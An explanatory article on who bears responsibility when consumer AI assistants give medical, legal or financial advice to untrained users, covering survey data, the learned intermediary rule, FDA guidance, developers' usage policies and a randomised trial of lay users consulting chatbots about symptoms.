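# Consumer AI assistants and untrained users: responsibility and safeguards

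## What does a professional user supply that a member of the public lacks?

Consumer AI assistants are conversational systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that members of the public use for their own purposes. People ask them about symptoms, tenancies, debts and family quarrels, questions they might otherwise have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or an adviser. The reply goes straight to the person who will act on it, which raises the questions of who is responsible for a wrong reply and what protects a person who cannot judge it.

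Most of these people are lay users. A lay user has no training in the field the question belongs to, whatever other skills they have. The developer trains the model and sets its default behaviour, and the deployer is the business or public body that offers the assistant to people. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model is only a deployer. It writes the chatbot's standing instructions and chooses which documents the chatbot can draw on. The customer may see only the bank's name.

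*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, uses a narrower definition, in which "advanced" assistants plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. Here, consumer assistants also include those that only answer questions, since an answer alone can do harm.

### Who asks, and about what

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, by OpenAI's count (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Seeking information and clarification is the largest category of non-work use in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which breaks down messages by country. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found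 that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so every day.

Health is the best-documented of the sensitive subjects, and the figures vary considerably with the wording of the question. In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 20% of US adults said they had used a chatbot "to get medical advice" (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). In June, Pew listed eight specific reasons, such as understanding a lab result, and 34% picked at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The June survey also found that 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The increase from 20% to 34% in four months is probably due more to the list of reasons than to new users. KFF, a health policy research organisation, puts the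 share at 32% for the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health in January 2026, according to OpenAI data reported by Axios (*40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026).

In Britain, the law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people over the winter of 2025–26. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 had been through a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so the sample may lean towards people comfortable with such tools.

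Estimates of how many people use AI for help with money differ so widely that they have to be read alongside the survey questions. In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, a Gallup study, Kemp found that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so that is about 13 or 14% of all adults. In a survey by J.D. Power, a market research firm, 51% of consumers said they had used an AI tool for "financial advice or information" in the past three months. "Information" presumably includes many small questions that most people wouldn't call guidance.

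Personal questions look rare or common depending on whether one counts messages or people. In the OpenAI study reported in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But one in ten US adults told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship.

Professionals use the same products as the public. In the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys’ AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of attorneys reported using AI, and 63% of those used ChatGPT, about twice the share for the most popular specialist legal tool. An attorney and a tenant may well be using the same software, in which case any difference in outcome has to come from something else.

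### One wrong answer, two people

In an invented example, a child who weighs 15 kg has a fever. The correct dose of a certain liquid medicine is 10 mg per kilogram every six hours, so the child should have 150 mg four times a day, or 600 mg in total. A pharmacist and a parent each type the medicine and the child's weight into an AI assistant, and both get the reply "150 mg every four hours". The amount per dose is right but the interval is too short, so anyone who follows the reply around the clock will give six doses a day, or 900 mg, which is 50% more than the child should have.

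Before typing the question, the pharmacist asks what else the child is taking and learns of a cold syrup that contains the same active ingredient under another brand name. The reply gives a dosing interval of four hours, which looks wrong to her because she has dispensed this medicine many times at six, so she checks a reference book. She converts the milligrams into millilitres for the strength of the bottle she is selling, and a colleague reads the label before it leaves the counter. If the fever had lasted five days instead of one, she would have sold nothing and sent the family to a doctor. Her name is on the record, and the family knows where to return.

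At the parent's kitchen table, this is what has become of those checks:

- Nobody asks about the cold syrup. The parent knows the child had some, but has no reason to think it belongs in the question. If it adds 150 mg a day, the total reaches 1,050 mg against a correct 600. An assistant can ask about other medicines, of course, but when it doesn't, the parent will not notice the gap.
- "Every four hours" does not look odd. The parent has no store of earlier doses to compare it with.
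- The reference book has a substitute, the leaflet in the box, which would settle the matter. This check survives if the parent still has the leaflet, can follow it and thinks to look.
- The parent converts milligrams to millilitres alone, and no second person reads the result.
- A parent who asks for a dose gets a dose. Whether this child needs a doctor is a separate question, and the parent would have to think of it.
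- Afterwards there is no pharmacist to go back to. The parent may never find out that there was a mistake, in which case nobody corrects it for the next family.

An invented case can show where the checks sit. How often their absence does harm is a matter for trials with real lay users.

A professional is also answerable for her advice. Better software might supply a reminder about cold syrup, but it cannot supply this accountability. A regulator can take away the pharmacist's licence, so a careless answer puts her living at risk. She owes the patient a duty of care, and a court can hold her to it. Her insurance can compensate a family she has harmed. American product-liability law calls a trained person who stands between a product's maker and a patient a "learned intermediary".

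Clients of other professions have similar protections that users of AI assistants lack. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, points out in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that a client of a regulated solicitor has professional oversight and an established complaints process, while a person who uses an AI legal tool directly "may have none of that". ITPro noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned people against treating ChatGPT as a therapist because no legal confidentiality covers the conversation. In finance, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, it tells investors that AI can inform a decision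 but "the final call is yours". This accurately describes where responsibility now lies, but it leaves the checking to the person least equipped to do it.

The professional body for American financial planners makes a stronger claim. On its website, it introduces Morga's *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance* (2026) by saying that planners have a fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the client's best interests, which AI cannot fulfil because it lacks a complete understanding of the person's finances and goals. Planners compete with these tools, and the reason they give is weaker than their point about duty. A human planner also knows only what the client discloses, and an assistant with access to someone's bank accounts might know more. The duty is the stronger argument because with a planner, unlike an assistant, the client has a person to hold to it.

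Professionals don't always check reliably. In Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals*, one in ten of the legal professionals surveyed said they now depend on AI to do their job. A pharmacist at the end of a long shift may approve the four-hour interval without checking it properly, but the family can still complain about the pharmacist.

The comparison also assumes that the parent could have reached a pharmacist. According to the Legal Services Board, around 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem get no professional help. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that among Americans who had used AI for health information in the past month, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not afford one. For such people, the assistant replaces a guess or a search engine, and may well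 be better than either.

Many others use an AI assistant alongside a professional, who can supply some of the missing checks. Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), but they were also younger, so the gap does not show that chatbots are drawing people away from lawyers.

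### Why customers shopping around do not drive out bad advice

Advice is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Businesses that sell bad products usually lose customers without anyone's supervision, as a restaurant does when it serves poor food, but those that sell bad advice may not. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence goods in 1973, adding it to two more familiar categories. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying, and an experience good, such as a meal, after trying it. *Contesting fake news* (2025), using a definition from the economic literature, describes credence goods as having attributes that "remain undetected even after consumption".

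The wrong dosing interval is a close example of this. For competition to remove it, parents would have to notice a bad result, trace it to the assistant and then switch. Most fevers pass whatever anyone does. Suppose 95 children in 100 recover without trouble on the right interval and 94 in 100 on the wrong one. Someone would need to follow about 8,000 children on each interval to tell those rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence, and a parent has only one or two. If a child is drowsy the next day, the cause could as easily be the fever as the medicine.

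A second opinion from a rival assistant does not help the parent much either. If the rival also gives four hours, the parent feels reassured but is still wrong. If it gives six, the parent has two fluent answers and no way to choose between them, though the disagreement might prompt a call to a pharmacist.

So customer satisfaction is poor evidence here. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health considered the information at least somewhat helpful. A developer can infer from this that the answers were clear and came when people wanted them, but our parent would have given the same rating to an answer with the wrong interval. Customers can judge speed, price and tone, so those are what competition will improve. Distrust does not seem to make up for what customers cannot judge. Kemp found that only 3% of Americans have a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise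 on money, but plenty of Americans consult it anyway.

Brookings' *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants?* (2025) gives the traditional warning that "buyer beware is always good advice" and suggests looking into a provider's record on privacy and data breaches. That record is worth checking, and outsiders can sometimes observe it, but it has no bearing on whether a dose is right.

Human experts also sell credence goods, and not always honestly. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) summarises research in which experts regularly used their information advantage to overcharge or defraud customers, and treats generative AI as a possible way to bypass them. The classic example is a mechanic who knows that a repair is unnecessary. An assistant's wrong interval is in one respect harder to deal with, because quite possibly nobody at the developer or the deployer knows about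 it either, and there is no dishonest seller to catch. Licences and professional duties developed partly because customers could not check quality themselves. Certification is another response to this problem. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) cites the economist Cathy Wessells for the point that buyers of credence goods generally trust an independent third party over the producer's own claims.

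### Everyone is a lay user of something

Lay users are often well educated. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of college graduates in the United States use chatbots for health, against 23% of people with a high-school education or less, and that use also rises with income. A surgeon who asks about capital gains tax is a lay user for that question. She may even be worse placed than a more hesitant person if years of being right in the operating theatre have made her quick to trust her sense of what sounds plausible.

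The deployer therefore cannot permanently sort its customers into experts and amateurs, since the same account may send a professional question at noon and a lay one at dinner. A person can also have expertise without being professionally answerable for how she uses it. If the feverish child is the pharmacist's own, she still asks herself about the cold syrup and still sees that four hours is wrong. But she is treating her own family at home, so there is no patient who could put her licence at risk or claim against her insurance.

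## How does responsibility move when no professional stands in between?

A pharmacist who checks a dose is also responsible for it, and an American legal rule is based on that dual role. The rule concerns drug makers and is decades older than chatbots. But it describes what is legally expected of the trained person between the drug maker and the patient, a role no one fills when a parent asks an assistant directly.

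### The learned intermediary rule

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use its product about dangers they would not expect. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug can warn the doctor instead. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, mention a pair of drugs that can serve as an example. Verapamil lowers blood pressure. Paxlovid, a Covid-19 treatment, contains ritonavir, which slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, so a patient who takes both can end up with dangerously low blood pressure. Responsibility for the warning then travels like this:

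1. The manufacturer knows what its drug does across many patients but not who is about to take it. It describes the interaction in the information it gives to prescribers.
2. The doctor knows, or can find out, that this particular patient takes verapamil.
3. If the warning to the doctor was adequate, the manufacturer has done its duty. A patient who comes to harm generally cannot sue it for failing to warn them in person.
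4. The doctor now owes the patient the warning. A patient who never receives it can sue the doctor for malpractice, or for treatment without informed consent.

So the duty to warn the patient still exists, but someone else holds it. Health law scholars Etkin and Joralemon stress that malpractice and consent law govern the doctor's part of that duty. Product liability covers only the manufacturer's part.

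The law firm Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) traces the rule's premises to *Reyes v. Wyeth*, a 1974 federal appeals decision: doctors have the specialised knowledge to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits, they have a direct relationship with the patient, and they are best placed to give a warning that fits that patient. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on clinical AI with a focus on paediatrics, adds that the rule also had a practical basis, because manufacturers had no feasible way to warn patients directly when the courts developed it.

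*Reyes* also shows where the rule stops. A baby in Texas contracted polio after a nurse at a county clinic gave her an oral vaccine, and no doctor had considered whether she should have it. Wyeth had reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine this way, and the court held that the company should have made sure a warning reached the parents.

A chatbot that speaks to the patient does best on the premise about knowledge. In a 2024 study that Etkin and Joralemon cite, ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil, but that was an older model, and a current one may well know better. The premise about a relationship fails. An assistant may remember earlier conversations, but nobody at the developer has taken this person on as a patient. Whether the assistant can fit a warning to the patient depends on what the patient types, and a patient may leave out the verapamil just as the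 parent left out the cold syrup. As for the practical reason, it now points the other way. A developer can reach every user at the very moment they ask, which no drug maker could do in 1974, so it has a weaker excuse for not warning them directly. (Whether such warnings work is a separate matter.)

The fever medicine in the dosing example is a slightly different case because families buy it without a prescription. Its maker therefore already addresses them directly, through the leaflet in the box. But the assistant gave the wrong interval, so the relevant company is the AI developer, and the question is whether anyone stands between it and the parent.

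### Behind the doctor, or in place of one

Etkin and Joralemon treat separately the case where a hospital builds AI into its records system to flag interactions or suggest doses, and a doctor still decides what reaches the patient. There the rule may also protect the AI developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient. Some scholars doubt that a doctor can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* goes further, arguing that if a model backs its advice with fluent but invented evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy clinician to detect the problem, which is the reverse of what the rule assumes.

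When a chatbot advises the patient directly, the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies. According to Etkin and Joralemon, courts have consistently held that a manufacturer owes its duty to the patient when no learned intermediary stands between them, although it remains unsettled which legal theory will apply to AI developers. They also note a pilot in Utah in which a platform called Doctronic renews some prescriptions itself, which raises licensing questions because the law normally reserves that task for licensed people.

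Winston & Strawn raise the possibility that AI might count as a learned intermediary. If the rule rests on doctors knowing more about drugs than patients do, it could extend to an AI system that also knows more. Drug makers might then have to supply warnings in a form such systems can process. The idea is attractive to drug makers, but it relies only on the difference in knowledge. A doctor who receives a warning also takes on a duty that the patient can enforce, but an assistant cannot take on a duty. Unless the assistant's developer accepted that duty, the rule would excuse the drug maker without making anyone else responsible.

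Some responsibility may also move back to doctors who never saw the chatbot's answer. Etkin and Joralemon argue that as AI advice becomes a foreseeable part of patients' lives, a doctor who fails to ask about it may fall below the standard of care. American clinicians already have to ask patients about every substance they take, including supplements and over-the-counter medicines. That covers a pill taken on a chatbot's advice, but not a prescription the patient has quietly stopped or a diagnosis they have settled on. Asking about AI use at the start of an appointment would bring these out. Patients seldom seem to volunteer the information. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% had never had a patient disclose AI use, though 30% believed that most of their patients used it. The question takes little time and seems worth asking, but it won't help people who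 have no appointment, such as the parent of a feverish child.

### Medical software for clinicians and for patients

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, draws a similar line for software. Under a 2016 statute, some programs that help clinicians make decisions fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's oversight of devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that dates from 29 January, explains the four conditions. A program must meet all of them:

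- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It works from medical information of the ordinary kind, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

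For the last condition, the FDA recommends that the software's maker explain in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The program should also show when information about the patient is missing or unusual. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because the clinician would not have time to check it. The FDA also expects automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, to get worse under time pressure.

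A dosing tool for pharmacists could probably meet these conditions. It might show the reference dose beside its own suggestion, with a warning that it has no list of the child's other medicines. The pharmacist would see "six hours" in the reference and "four hours" in the suggestion, and stop. Offering a single recommendation would once have put the tool in more doubt, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

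The exemption no longer applies if the same company offers the same tool to parents. The FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device". The statute exempts only software for professionals who can check it, even if a careful parent could have compared the two intervals just as easily.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the January guidance as silent on consumer-facing tools. That slightly overstates the case, since the guidance has a passage about patients and caregivers, but it does offer little help. The FDA applies other policies to patient software, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the device rules against products it considers low-risk. Whether a product counts as a medical device also depends on its purpose.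 An activity monitor is not a medical device if nobody intends or markets it for a medical purpose, and the developer of a general-purpose assistant can make the same argument. The strength of that argument presumably depends on how the company advertises the assistant.

In August the FDA returned to the subject with a discussion paper on generative AI. It would rank a software function's risk by how far the software directs or takes an action and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. "150 mg every four hours" would rank well above a general article about fevers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. According to the FDA paper, the manufacturer of a finished device has to evaluate it, even if it runs on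 another company's model, while the model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA. If a chatbot counted as a device, most of the testing would therefore fall to the company that turned the model into a medical product.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not even draft guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

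### The same line in the developers' own rules

AI developers put rules about high-risk advice in the terms their customers accept. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, said in *Usage policy update* (2025) that its requirements for high-risk uses, such as legal and financial ones, applied when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". Its reasoning was presumably similar to that of the 2016 statute, since a business that buys an analysis can employ someone to check it.

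Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* replaces this with a more detailed test, which in effect asks Anthropic's customers to restore a learned intermediary. A qualified person with the authority to change a high-risk recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches "an individual who might rely on it" or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. This person "remains responsible" for the accuracy of what the individual receives, and the individual must be told that AI was involved.

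The medical category covers diagnosis, treatment and medication, "including dose". Legal advice on a person's own case is on the list too, as are personal tax advice and recommendations to buy or sell particular investments. Several things fall outside the requirements:

- general information that nobody has applied to the individual's circumstances, for example an explanation of how a treatment works
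- wellness content about sleep, diet or exercise
- help in understanding advice that a qualified person has already given
- research and drafts that are not themselves the final recommendation
- the use of a fixed formula, where the model exercises no judgement about the individual

Decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, can also go ahead without review where the law permits.

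Suppose a pharmacy chain puts Claude into its app, and a parent types in the medicine and the child's weight. The reply gives a dose for a particular child, so it is hard to call general information. The chain might point to the exclusion for formulas, since 10 mg per kilogram for a 15 kg child is simple arithmetic, but the mistake was in the interval between doses, which did not come from that formula. On the natural reading, the chain needs a pharmacist to review the answer before the parent sees it.

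If the parent asks Claude the same question directly, in Anthropic's own app, the policy's requirements apply to the parent, because the policy covers "anyone who submits inputs", including individuals. Read literally, it would require the parent to find a qualified reviewer before acting on a recommendation about a child's medicine. Anthropic very likely does not intend this. The requirements more plausibly bind people and companies who use Claude to advise or decide about others in some organised way. On that reading, however, nobody has to review the answer the parent receives, because Anthropic imposes the duty on its users and not on itself. None of the exclusions mentions a person asking about their own case. The policy could be clearer here, since a very large number of people use Claude this way.

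OpenAI's rule has recently become more explicit on this point. An earlier version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. ChatGPT still gave tailored advice, meaning recommendations for one person's circumstances, although the wording could have suggested that it would stop. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* observed that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice as before. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, the ban covers "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind. A parent who asks ChatGPT about a dose is doing neither, and so is free to ask.

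Anthropic requires a pharmacy chain to have each high-risk recommendation reviewed before it goes out. OpenAI requires "appropriate involvement" by a professional, which might mean a pharmacist who approves the app's design but never sees its answers. OpenAI also limits its rule to advice that requires a licence, and it is debatable whether reading out the dosing interval from a leaflet requires one. It separately bans automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, but that ban does not apply when a parent measures and gives the dose.

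In these policies, both companies therefore ask more of a business that passes on advice than of their own consumer products. There is a case for this, because a chain that offers dosing advice under a pharmacy's name invites more trust than a general-purpose assistant, and ChatGPT receives too many personal questions for each one to be reviewed. Still, the parent cannot judge the answer in either app.

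### Four views of who owes what

*AI in Healthcare*, a Hastings Center bioethics briefing by Jayaram and Owens, asks whether the technology vendor or the patient is accountable if a chatbot wrongly reassures someone who then delays urgent care, but leaves the question open. Four ideas account for much of the disagreement, and the table applies each one to the wrong dosing interval. The table covers the case where the parent used the pharmacy chain's app, so the developer and the deployer are separate companies.

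| Idea | Developer | Deployer (the pharmacy chain) | User (the parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties grow with the other party's dependence | Test the dosing answers that parents actually receive; train the model to ask about other medicines | Supply a checked dosing table and a way to reach a pharmacist | Give the child's weight and medicines as accurately as possible |
| Companies that hold personal information are fiduciaries | Keep the child's details confidential; never bend an answer towards its own profit | Do not steer the parent to the chain's own brand | No special duty |
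| Adults may decide for themselves | Answer the question; be open about doubt and sources | Make the leaflet easy to find | Read the leaflet; accept the result of ignoring a warning they understood |
| Blame should not land on whoever is nearest | Answer for errors that only the developer could detect | Do not appoint a reviewer who has no time to review | Answer only for what they could control |

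The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people owe special care to those whose interests depend on what they do, whether or not they promised it. A parent who asks about a medicine at two in the morning, with no leaflet and no open pharmacy, depends almost completely on the assistant's answer, much more than a parent who has the leaflet. The developer cannot tell from the question which parent is asking, so it has to design for the first, even though the second may then have to answer an extra question or two.

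An obvious objection is that this creates duties nobody agreed to. The author of a popular blog about children's illnesses has dependent readers too, and few people would hold her to a doctor's standard. Etkin and Joralemon's account of why AI advice differs from a medical website helps with this. The answer responds to the person's own details and so looks like individual counsel, and in one experiment lay people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from a doctor's. A company whose product invites that much reliance is in a weaker position than the blogger to complain about the duty. Another worry is that a company could escape its duty by refusing every question about doses. Goodin's principle seems to cover this, because a parent with nowhere else to turn is vulnerable to a refusal as well. (Whether restricting advice leaves people better off is a question for evidence.)

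**Fiduciary duty.** In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin compared online companies to doctors and lawyers. He proposed that they owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower than a doctor's, because users have to trust them with personal information and cannot see what happens to it. Given what people tell consumer assistants, they fit this description better than most of the services he had in mind.

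Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and cannot also be loyal to users if the company earns its money by exploiting their data or attention. They also feared that such a mild duty would replace tougher measures, such as breaking up dominant firms. Balkin replied to the first point that shareholders are only entitled to profits made within the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. That seems right as a matter of law, but directors would still be tempted to exploit users for profit.

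The dosing example shows a different weakness in Balkin's duties. The chain would have breached a duty of loyalty if it had tuned its app to recommend six doses a day to sell more syrup. But nobody betrayed the parent in the example, and an honest mistake about the interval is a failure of care. Balkin's duties mainly address misuse of information, so they are better suited to adverts and hidden commissions than to wrong answers.

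People often take risks with their own health and money, and most do not want a professional's permission to ask a question. Etkin and Joralemon are concerned about liability, but they do not think patients are wrong to seek prescribing advice from AI, and they point to people who cannot see or afford a doctor. That freedom comes with some responsibility. The lawyer Brenda Leong told Bloomberg Government that people have to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

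The care expected of users ought to depend on what they are able to do. The parent can read a leaflet but cannot be expected to sense, as the pharmacist did, that four hours is too short. People also need some idea of a risk before they can choose to run it, and an answer that expresses no doubt doesn't give them one. The child who would take the extra 300 mg a day made no choice, so autonomy is a much better defence of an adult's right to ask about their own medicine.

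The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The blame placed on that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. Her main cases were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, official and public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems they were trying to control.

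*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls it a "legal fiction" that AI systems only ever advise clinicians. The paper argues that this fiction always places liability on the professional who missed the error, even though professionals are very unlikely to catch most such errors in daily practice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026, groups representing health care providers were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for generative AI devices. These groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to dispute that the makers understand the system better.

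Elish wrote about trained operators. With a consumer assistant, the nearest human is the parent, who has no training and no view of the system but who measured out the syrup. If the child falls ill, relatives and doctors will ask why the parent didn't read the leaflet. That's a reasonable question, and a parent who read "every six hours" and gave the medicine every four anyway deserves some of the blame. Elish warns about where blame tends to go but does not settle how to divide it. *Beyond Automation*, on medical responsibility, offers the principle that "responsibility can be distributed without becoming dissolved". Here that would mean asking which errors each party could have caught. Only the developer, or a deployer that keeps good records, could discover that the assistant gives the same wrong dosing interval to thousands of parents.

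The warning also applies to the qualified person Anthropic's policy requires. Suppose the pharmacy chain tries to comply by assigning one pharmacist to approve 400 answers in an eight-hour shift. Even if she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each answer and no chance to ask the parent about a cold syrup. This would hardly be the meaningful review Anthropic requires, but if she approves the answer with the four-hour interval, her name will be on the approval.

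## What goes wrong when untrained people consult an assistant?

The dosing example shows which checks disappear when a parent asks an assistant instead of a pharmacist. To find out how often people go wrong without those checks, researchers have to watch lay users consult an assistant and score the users' decisions. An Oxford-led trial found that scoring the assistant's answers alone can be very misleading.

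### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 UK adults handled medical scenarios as though they were ill at home. LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind consumer assistants. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

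Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each case. A participant who named at least one condition from the combined list got credit, and wrong guesses did not reduce that credit.

The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three used a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them chose a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service. Each participant did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also put the scenarios directly to the models.

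| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

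On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with an assistant. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 33% of assistant users had succeeded, for example, the control group's figure would be about 46%.

The assistants made no significant difference to whether people chose the right level of care, which matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. About 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary. On their own, the models picked the right level in 56.3% of cases, so a participant who gave them every fact and followed their advice exactly would still have been wrong more than 40% of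 the time.

### How a right answer gets lost

Given the full scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95 out of 100 cases. When it talked with participants, it mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 cases, and participants included one in their final answers in fewer than 35. So roughly 29 of the cases GPT-4o got right with the full scenario were lost because no relevant condition came up in conversation, and at least 31 more were lost because the participant left it out of the final answer.

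That split is rough. The researchers asked the model directly for the relevant conditions, while a participant might have asked only what to do about the pain, so some of the first drop may come from the different question rather than missing facts. Participants could also name a condition they already knew about, even if GPT-4o had never mentioned it. If any did, fewer than 35 people kept a good suggestion from the model, and the second loss is larger than it looks. On the other hand, the assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and participants listed only 1.33, so they had fewer chances to include a right one.

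Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, points out that working out a diagnosis from an incomplete account is a central part of clinical training.

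These participants could read the whole scenario in plain language and still left out details. Real patients have no such text and must first notice which sensations are worth reporting. But they can feel where it hurts and have much more reason to keep asking, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

In the scenario about the student's headache, the cause was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly.

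Sudden onset is an important warning sign, so there was some reason for the model to treat the second message as more urgent. But a lay user can't be expected to know how important it is to mention, and a doctor would have asked about it. Even without that detail, the model made a dangerous mistake in advising the user to lie down, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

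The models made other obvious mistakes. In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In another, it gave a participant in Britain an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some participants handled such mistakes well, and one steered Llama 3 back to the right diagnosis after it had misinterpreted the symptoms.

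The other loss came after the model had made a good suggestion. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned were on the doctors' list, so picking from them at random would have scored about the same. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so their own judgement added very little. When asked to explain their choices, two participants seemed to have treated the model like a person. One said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

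Many participants here dropped a correct answer from the assistant. This is the opposite of overreliance, the problem people often worry about, which means accepting an assistant's wrong answers. The participants needed to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which is called appropriate reliance, and it is hard to see how they could have done that without knowing some medicine.

Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. Their results for each scenario did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Presumably the language models described their symptoms more completely than most people do.

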